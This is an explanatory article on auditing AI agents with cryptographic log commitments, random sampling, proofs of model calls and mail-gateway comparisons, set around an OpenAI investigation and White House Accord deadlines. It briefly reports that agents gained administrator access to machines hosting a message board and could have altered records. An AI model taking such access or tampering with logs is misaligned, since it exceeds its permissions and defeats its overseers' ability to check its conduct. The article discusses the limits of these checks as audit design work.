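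Confidential inspection and cryptography work well together, and the OpenAI investigation shows where commitments would have helped.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction but couldn't check. OpenAI also chose which transcripts to provide. The first 285 or so came from a search for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from a simpler search for the name of the message board. If OpenAI had published a root and a count for all its transcripts as it saved them, the investigators could have chosen runs themselves and confirmed that nobody had changed the transcripts since.

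The team tested completeness by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, though a random sample of 100 could be off by about six percentage points either way. Checking from the board to the transcripts is the right direction for a completeness test, but OpenAI supplied both sets of data.

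The board's own history was less certain. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that hosted it, so they could have deleted or edited messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. A root from 13 July, held by an outsider, would have exposed any such change, but few companies would think of publishing roots for a store of software packages. An operator can commit only to the logs it knows will matter, unless it protects every system it has. In January, Brundage and colleagues judged that level of audit infeasible.

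The auditor can also make cryptographic commitments. METR could have published a salted hash of its private report alongside the public one. If a court obtained the private report years later, it could check that METR had written exactly that text in August 2026. The hash would have revealed none of the redacted passages, so OpenAI would have lost no confidentiality.

### Opening 3,000 records out of a million

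Random sampling reduces both the reading and the number of secrets the auditor sees. Suppose that 1,000 of the operator's million records are violations, such as external emails marked as unapproved. The audit could go like this:

1. The operator publishes the log's root and the number of records.
2. A randomness beacon publishes its next value, and both parties use it to calculate the same 3,000 record numbers.
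3. The operator opens those records and supplies an inclusion proof for each.
4. The auditor checks the proofs and reads the records.

Publishing the root first stops the operator from tailoring the log to the sample, and using the beacon stops the auditor from picking records that would interest the operator's competitors.

Let *N* be the number of records, *K* the number of violations and *n* the size of the sample. The probability of finding at least one violation is

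*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)ⁿ

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* records from *a*. Here, that is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Each inclusion proof takes 640 bytes, so all 3,000 take about 1.9 MB. The operator could cut this to about 0.7 MB by sending each hash that several proofs share only once.

Sampling works much less well for rare violations:

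| Violations among one million records | Chance that 3,000 records include one | Records to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 26% | 29,500 |
| 10 | 3% | 259,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 950,000 |

If record 417 were the only violation, the operator would have to open almost the whole log to give the auditor a good chance of finding it. If the auditor checks 3,000 records and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident only that the whole log contains fewer than about 1,000 violations. A customer might accept that level of assurance for an ordinary office policy, but it doesn't support the claim that a person approved every email.

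Narrowing the sample lets the auditor open far fewer records. Suppose 50,000 of the records are flagged as external emails, and all 1,000 violations are among them. One flagged record in 50 is then a violation, so the auditor needs to open only about 150 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The auditor should also open some unflagged records, in case the harness mislabelled emails.

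The operator might claim to have lost the keys to some of the sampled records. If it had destroyed the keys to all 1,000 violating records, a sample of 3,000 would include, on average, three that it couldn't open. The contract should count any record the operator can't open as a violation, unless the operator can show that it deleted the contents for a legitimate reason, such as a privacy request.

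The sample can find only violations that the log records. An email that never entered the log can't be drawn, and a false approval looks the same as a real one. To look for missing emails, the auditor can apply the same formula to a log kept by a second writer, such as a mail gateway. If 1,000 of a million deliveries in the gateway's log were missing from the operator's log, checking 3,000 random deliveries would find at least one of them about 95% of the time.

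### What the worked audit costs

The figures below are based on three assumptions. Each of the million records involves one model call with 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply. The model is about the size of the one Sable was built to prove. The operator anchors a root after every 100 records on the cheaper blockchain network from *Agent Flight Recorder*.

| | For 3,000 sampled records | For all one million |
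|---|---|---|
| Anchoring the log | $23, because the whole log needs anchoring | $23 |
| Proving the model calls | $192 | $64,000 |
| Time on one GPU | 3.2 days | 2.9 years |
| Size of the model proofs | 0.4 TB | 141 TB |
| Time to check them on one processor core | 16 hours | 220 days |

The operator would need about 12 GPUs running constantly to keep up with proving every call during the quarter. Agents often work with longer texts, which cost more to prove. Solberg reports 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, or about 28 cents at the same hourly price. At that length, proving the sample would cost about $830, and proving all million calls would cost about $275,000. Proving four of the shorter calls together takes 253 seconds, which lowers the cost to about 4.4 cents per call.

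About 19,000 Sable proofs are enough to recover a secret model's weights, so sampling also keeps the weights hidden for longer. Proving all million calls would give the auditor enough proofs in the first two days. At 3,000 proofs a quarter, it would take about 19 months.

It is harder to estimate how long a zero-knowledge proof for the email rule would take. Solberg also built a circuit for the BLAKE3 hash function, and the main part of its proof takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block. If each salted record fills four blocks, the records and their tree come to about five million blocks, so this part would take about 14 seconds. A complete proof would take longer, because it must also commit to the data, check the approval signatures and keep the records hidden. But the estimate suggests that hashing a million records is no longer the obstacle.

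People's time probably costs more than any of this. If an auditor spends two minutes on each opened record, 3,000 records take 100 hours. At OpenAI, three investigators worked on site for up to 18 person-days in total, not counting any work elsewhere. Their $400,000 of model use comes to about $300 per transcript, although that sum also covered experiments and analysis of the message board.

Anchoring the log and proving the sampled model calls would cost $215, less than a thousandth of the $300,000 that Brundage and colleagues give as the low end for the most basic kind of audit. An operator that already pays for an audit therefore has little reason to refuse the cryptography because of its running costs. The $215 does not include engineering, however. The prototype of *Agent Flight Recorder* is only about 1,500 lines of code, but connecting such a recorder to every system an agent can use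 would take much more work.

### The deadlines under the White House Accord

The six companies that signed the accord with President Trump will soon have to decide what to show their auditors. The signatories agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, as reported by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The full list comes from Stan:

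| Due by | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over model safety, an outside auditor, and a public schedule for building technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Basic company standards for those controls and, as a goal rather than a firm promise, a compliance review by independent board members |

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also stresses that the commitments are voluntary. One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor can hardly check that without logs of what the models accessed, yet none of the listed commitments mentions logs. The EU's AI Act doesn't require protected logs either. The AIMS draft does, but it is unfinished and optional.

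The companies could fill this gap in the minimum standards due in January by promising to publish a root for their access logs every hour. Ideally, they would start before the auditors begin work, because a root published in January can't show whether anyone altered the July logs before then.

### Matching the tool to the question

For the email claim, an auditor would probably combine hourly roots, a random sample, a comparison with the mail gateway, and interviews about anything those checks find. The operator would have to reveal a few thousand records instead of a million. The table shows the least demanding tool that can adequately answer each question.

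| Auditor's question | Cheapest adequate tool | What it reveals | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed record 417 since January? | An inclusion proof, checked against a root saved in January | That record and its position in the log | The hash function |
| Did the record exist by 14 January? | A trusted timestamp on the root, with an inclusion proof | The record to the auditor, and a hash to the timestamp authority | The authority's clock, honesty and key security |
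| Has everyone seen the same log? | Roots in a transparency log with independent witnesses | When the operator publishes roots | Enough of the witnesses, and that everyone checks the same log |
| Are unapproved emails common in the log? | A random sample, opened after the operator publishes the root | About 3,000 records, or 150 if flags identify the external emails | That the log is complete and its entries are true |
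| Does every external email in the log have an approval? | A zero-knowledge proof of the rule | The answer and the number of emails | The circuit, whoever controls the approval key, and that the log is complete |
| Which model wrote a reply? | Hardware attestation, or Sable for a sample of replies from a model with public weights | The program's identity with attestation, or the prompt and reply with Sable | The chip maker and the machine's physical security, or Sable's cryptography and code |
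| Did the agent send an email that isn't in the log? | A comparison with the mail gateway's log | The number of unmatched emails and the fields compared | Whoever runs the gateway, and that no email can bypass it |
| Did the named person really approve an email? | An interview, checked against the authorization server's records | The approval and what the person knew about the email | The person's memory and honesty |
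| Why did the agents act as they did, and what else went wrong? | Confidential inspection | Everything the operator provides | The operator's choice of records. The public must also trust the auditor. |
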